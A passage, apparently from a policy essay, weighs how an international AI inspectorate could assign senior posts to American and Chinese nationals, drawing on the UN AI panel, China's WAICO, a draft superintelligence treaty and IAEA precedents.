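None of these arrangements commits either government to admit a foreign inspector. Giving an American a senior post would also do little to overcome the US objection, since Trump opposes global rules on AI no matter who enforces them.

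Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a broader plan to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes no inspectorate and leaves open who would employ these experts and which countries they would come from. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to join. If they do, the experts' nationality will probably come up early.

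### Seats on the UN's AI panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, already has rules on nationality. It summarises research once a year and has no inspection powers. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

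A draft that the United Nations (2025) published in June for its AI panel allowed at most two members of the same nationality and did not mention affiliation. The United Nations (2025) draft of 17 July limited affiliation but not nationality, and the final text limits both. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* objects that this may exclude some of the best experts. An inspectorate would still need similar limits, because with a limit on nationality alone, one American company could fill many seats with employees from different countries.

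The United States and China each got two members on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The US government still opposed the panel. It called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", demanded a recorded vote on the list of members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China merely urged the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own expertise.

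This is only a weak test of whether giving a country's nationals places wins that country's acceptance, because the two Americans do not represent the US government, which gained little from their presence. Ukraine abstained, and its representative said that the Russian member helped to run a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. A rule that members serve in a personal capacity evidently does not reassure a government at war with the member's country.

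### China's new organisation

China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as independent and intergovernmental. Soon after the signing in July 2026, it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports that a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The organisation was still settling its leadership at that point, and SESEC's summary of the founding agreement mentions no rule on staff nationality.

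Its priorities are training, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work, so it is not an inspectorate. As long as one of the two rival powers stays outside it, it also can't show how they would share posts. But it does give China another option, because a government that already hosts an AI organisation has less need of a deputy's post in one hosted elsewhere.

### A draft treaty that relies on vetoes

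The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²².

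Under the draft, an Executive Council governs the inspectorate by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. The council appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once, and each of the two governments can veto the inspectorate's decisions. The article that creates the post sets no nationality for the director-general or for the heads of the seven divisions. Since each government could block the other's candidate, the director-general would probably come from a third country. But either government could also refuse a second term, so the director-general would have reason to please both, just as a UN secretary-general has reason to please the permanent members of the Security Council.

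The draft instead sets nationality requirements at the data centre. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval for each run above the lower limit, and either may refuse. The two countries also supply auditors who are based inside high-risk organisations. The inspectorate must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, so that each can reach its own conclusions.

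Scher and colleagues evidently expect each power to trust its own people more than any international staff. That is probably realistic, and it makes the deputies' nationality much less important for access to declared sites. It does not help much with suspected violations, because a short-notice visit to a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so either power could prevent one on its own territory. The Council also determines whether a state has broken the agreement, apparently by consensus too, so an accused power would not need a friendly deputy to block that finding.

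Defenders of the draft could answer that the other power would still have its own evidence and could act on it, since the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. But every other government would have to choose between an American and a Chinese version of the facts, which an inspectorate ought to prevent.

### How AI inspection would differ from nuclear inspection

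Cases about a deputy's own government are rare at the IAEA but would be routine in an AI inspectorate. Divided loyalty would also come from sources other than governments.

Most of the experts work for the companies that would be inspected. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to the most advanced models probably number in the hundreds. The IAEA had about 245 inspectors in 2010. An AI inspectorate of that size would need about one in twenty of these technical staff if it recruited only from them. Many recruits would presumably own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. An American deputy might be lenient with one American developer and hard on its competitor, even if no government had asked for this.

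Inspectors would also see much more valuable secrets. Under the draft treaty, a developer must show the inspectorate all its training code and data to get a run approved. The draft requires supervised, logged access and forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but nobody can stop them remembering a clever method. A government may therefore want its rival's nationals kept out even if it expects them to report honestly.

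Delay also does more damage. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a deputy spends several months asking for further explanations, the developer may by then have finished training the model and copied it elsewhere.

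An AI inspectorate has the advantage that its inspectors can repeat some of a developer's declared computations and compare the results. A second team can therefore check the first, and a biased deputy would find it hard to dispute both teams' results. This works only for declared computations, not for those in a data centre that nobody has told the inspectorate about.

### Five arrangements and the quarrel over trust

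Supporters of reserved posts argue that great powers will not admit inspectors they do not trust. Opponents reply that a finding signed by a rival's national convinces nobody. Both have a point, but they are talking about different jobs, inspecting sites and writing the conclusions. A government can object to individual inspectors without having one of its nationals as the deputy who supervises them. Under the IAEA's model provisions, the director general consults a state about the inspectors proposed for it, and the draft treaty requires the inspected state's approval of the team for a short-notice visit.

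| Arrangement | Closest precedent | Main way a finding could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No American or Chinese national reviews or decides findings | the IAEA's safeguards department | outside pressure on the officials who do |
| American and Chinese deputies run other departments | the IAEA's management and nuclear energy departments | leaks, or control of money and computers |
| An American and a Chinese deputy must both sign | the Soviet plan for a "college" at the UN | one of them refuses |
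| An American and a Chinese deputy may dissent but not block | UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners | a warning to the operator, or a dissent written to discredit the report |
| Each power offers a slate, and the official serves one term | Britain's slate for humanitarian affairs in 2015 | the official's hopes of a later job |

### Keeping both powers out of the findings

Smaller states would probably like the first arrangement best, because neither of the strongest governments would have a national judging cases. Washington and Moscow each put up with Swedes at the head of the IAEA for 36 years because its rival did not get the job either. Washington and Beijing might accept the first arrangement for the same reason, and because it would also keep each country's senior officials away from the code of the other's AI companies.

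The United States and China would find it hard to agree on who is neutral. In *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker, but Britain is a close American ally, so Beijing could reasonably object to a British chief inspector. Votes at the International Court of Justice suggest that officials from many other countries would also lean toward one side. A chief inspector from one camp and a deputy from the other might be the best the two governments could agree on.

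The two powers would also keep trying to influence whoever held the post, as the US mission in Vienna did when it cultivated the IAEA's Finnish head of safeguards. They could still reject findings signed by a neutral official, as Russia rejected the Douma report.

The ban should cover only those who choose sites, review drafts or decide what goes to the governing board. Americans and Chinese could still work as analysts in mixed teams, where each would see only part of a case and so have less to leak.

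### Posts in other departments

The first arrangement could easily also give each power a department that has nothing to do with findings. The American management post at the IAEA gave the United States jobs and information, and there is no sign that it damaged the inspections. Both powers would probably accept such posts, though by Kleine's reasoning they would not give up influence over the findings to get them.

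Finding two suitable divisions is also difficult, because only one of the seven in the draft treaty, administration and finance, clearly lies outside verification. The two powers would have to share it, or the founders would have to create another. A division that develops new monitoring methods would suit an American or Chinese engineer well, but its head would know the weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment.

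Even the top administrative post carries risk. The IAEA's management department also runs the agency's computing. In an AI inspectorate, the same arrangement would give a national of one power control over the systems that hold the evidence and the inspectors' travel bookings. The inspectors would need their own network, which the deputy for administration could not read, and their own budget, which the deputy could not cut.

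### Two deputies who must both sign

The United States and China would accept joint signature most readily, since neither could face a finding that its own national had not agreed to. Other states would have little reason to trust an absence of findings under this arrangement. In the worked example with invented numbers, joint signature cut the share of true findings that reached the board by two fifths.

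One argument for this arrangement is that a finding against China would be almost impossible to dismiss if a Chinese deputy had signed it. But the Chinese government would know this too, and would press the deputy hardest when the signature mattered most. An American deputy would face the same pressure from Washington.

The draft treaty makes better use of double signatures, because its inspectors sign permissions. If one of them refuses, the training run does not start. A disagreement therefore delays a run instead of hiding a violation, as it would if findings needed both signatures. Inspectors could abuse this power to hold up a rival's lawful work. If they refused lawful runs as often as the deputies in the worked example passed on false accusations, about 31 per cent of those runs would have to wait. But each power would have runs waiting for the other's signature, which might make both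 more reasonable.

Other states might also resent a system of permissions, because a French or Indian company would need both signatures while its own government had no say. And the inspectorate would still need another way to decide on findings, because a developer who trains a model in secret will not ask for permission.

### Two deputies who may dissent

In the fourth arrangement, a chief inspector from a third country decides. The American and Chinese deputies read the draft, question the analysts and may attach a signed dissent. UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners had a similar right to comment on Hans Blix's reports.

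A government that mainly fears false accusations would get most of what it needs, because its national could see the evidence and answer it before the board met. A government that wants to stop true accusations would get very little and would probably refuse. Negotiators might therefore learn something about a government's motives from whether it accepted.

Dissents can serve as propaganda. Russia heavily publicized the leaked objections from OPCW staff over Douma, and an official dissent would carry more authority than a leak. But the chief inspector could answer it in the same document. If the Chinese deputy dissented from every finding about China and the American deputy from every finding about the United States, readers would soon discount both deputies' dissents, and a finding without a dissent would be more convincing.

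A more serious danger is that a deputy quietly warns the operator. On the invented figures, this would cut the share of true findings that reach the board from 86 to 63 per cent. The chief inspector should keep inspection plans from both deputies and show them the case only after the inspectors have copied the logs. The deputies should also have a deadline for comments, so that they can't block a case by asking questions.

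The draft treaty is much weaker on this point. It gives an inspected state up to 24 hours to open a suspected site. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but they can't stop anyone inside from deleting files.

### A slate and a single term

Governments could combine a slate with any arrangement that reserves posts, because a slate only determines who fills a post. The two powers would like slates because they would control the lists of candidates, though the inspectorate's head could reject a bad candidate, as Ban Ki-moon did in 2015.

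Slates of candidates would be more useful in an AI inspectorate than they have been at the UN. If candidates made the kind of disclosures that the UN's AI panel requires, the head could choose someone who owns no shares in the companies under inspection and has not recently worked for any of them. The rules could also require each slate to include someone from outside government, though a government could still fill its slate with people who owe it their careers.

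Officials who serve a single fixed term don't have to please anybody to be reappointed. But they do have to find another job afterwards, and that concern may grow as the term runs out. Voeten found that judges with insecure careers sided more with their own governments, which is a reason to prefer long terms and people near the end of their careers. However, the field changes so fast that an engineer who left a leading developer eight years ago would know little about its current methods. A term of five or six years may be a sensible compromise.

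The same rule should apply to the director-general. A director-general who needs both powers' consent for a second term, as in the draft treaty, is unlikely to choose the most independent candidate on either list.

### Recusal and later jobs

Ralph Bunche stayed out of the UN's handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis because he was American, and an AI inspectorate could likewise require its deputies to withdraw from cases about their own countries. But if only the American deputy withdrew from a case about an American company, the Chinese deputy would review it alone, and a rival's national is the person most likely to pass on a false accusation. Both deputies would therefore have to withdraw from cases about either country. They would then have so little to do that the inspectorate might as well adopt the first arrangement and keep them out of the findings altogether.

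Recusal is more practical for ties to companies. A deputy who once worked for a developer can hand that developer's cases to a colleague, provided the colleague has not worked for a competitor. Few colleagues may qualify, because there are only a few large developers.

Feltman proposes that UN officials resign from government service and be barred from certain government jobs for one year after leaving the UN. These rules would also help an AI inspectorate, which should extend both to jobs at the companies it inspects, since a well-paid job at a developer could influence an official as much as a ministry could.

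Feltman admits that the bar on later jobs might be hard to enforce. The inspectorate could keep paying former officials a salary during the year and withhold part of the pension of anyone who broke the rule. This might deter them from joining an ordinary employer, but a government or rich company that badly wanted an official could easily make up the loss.
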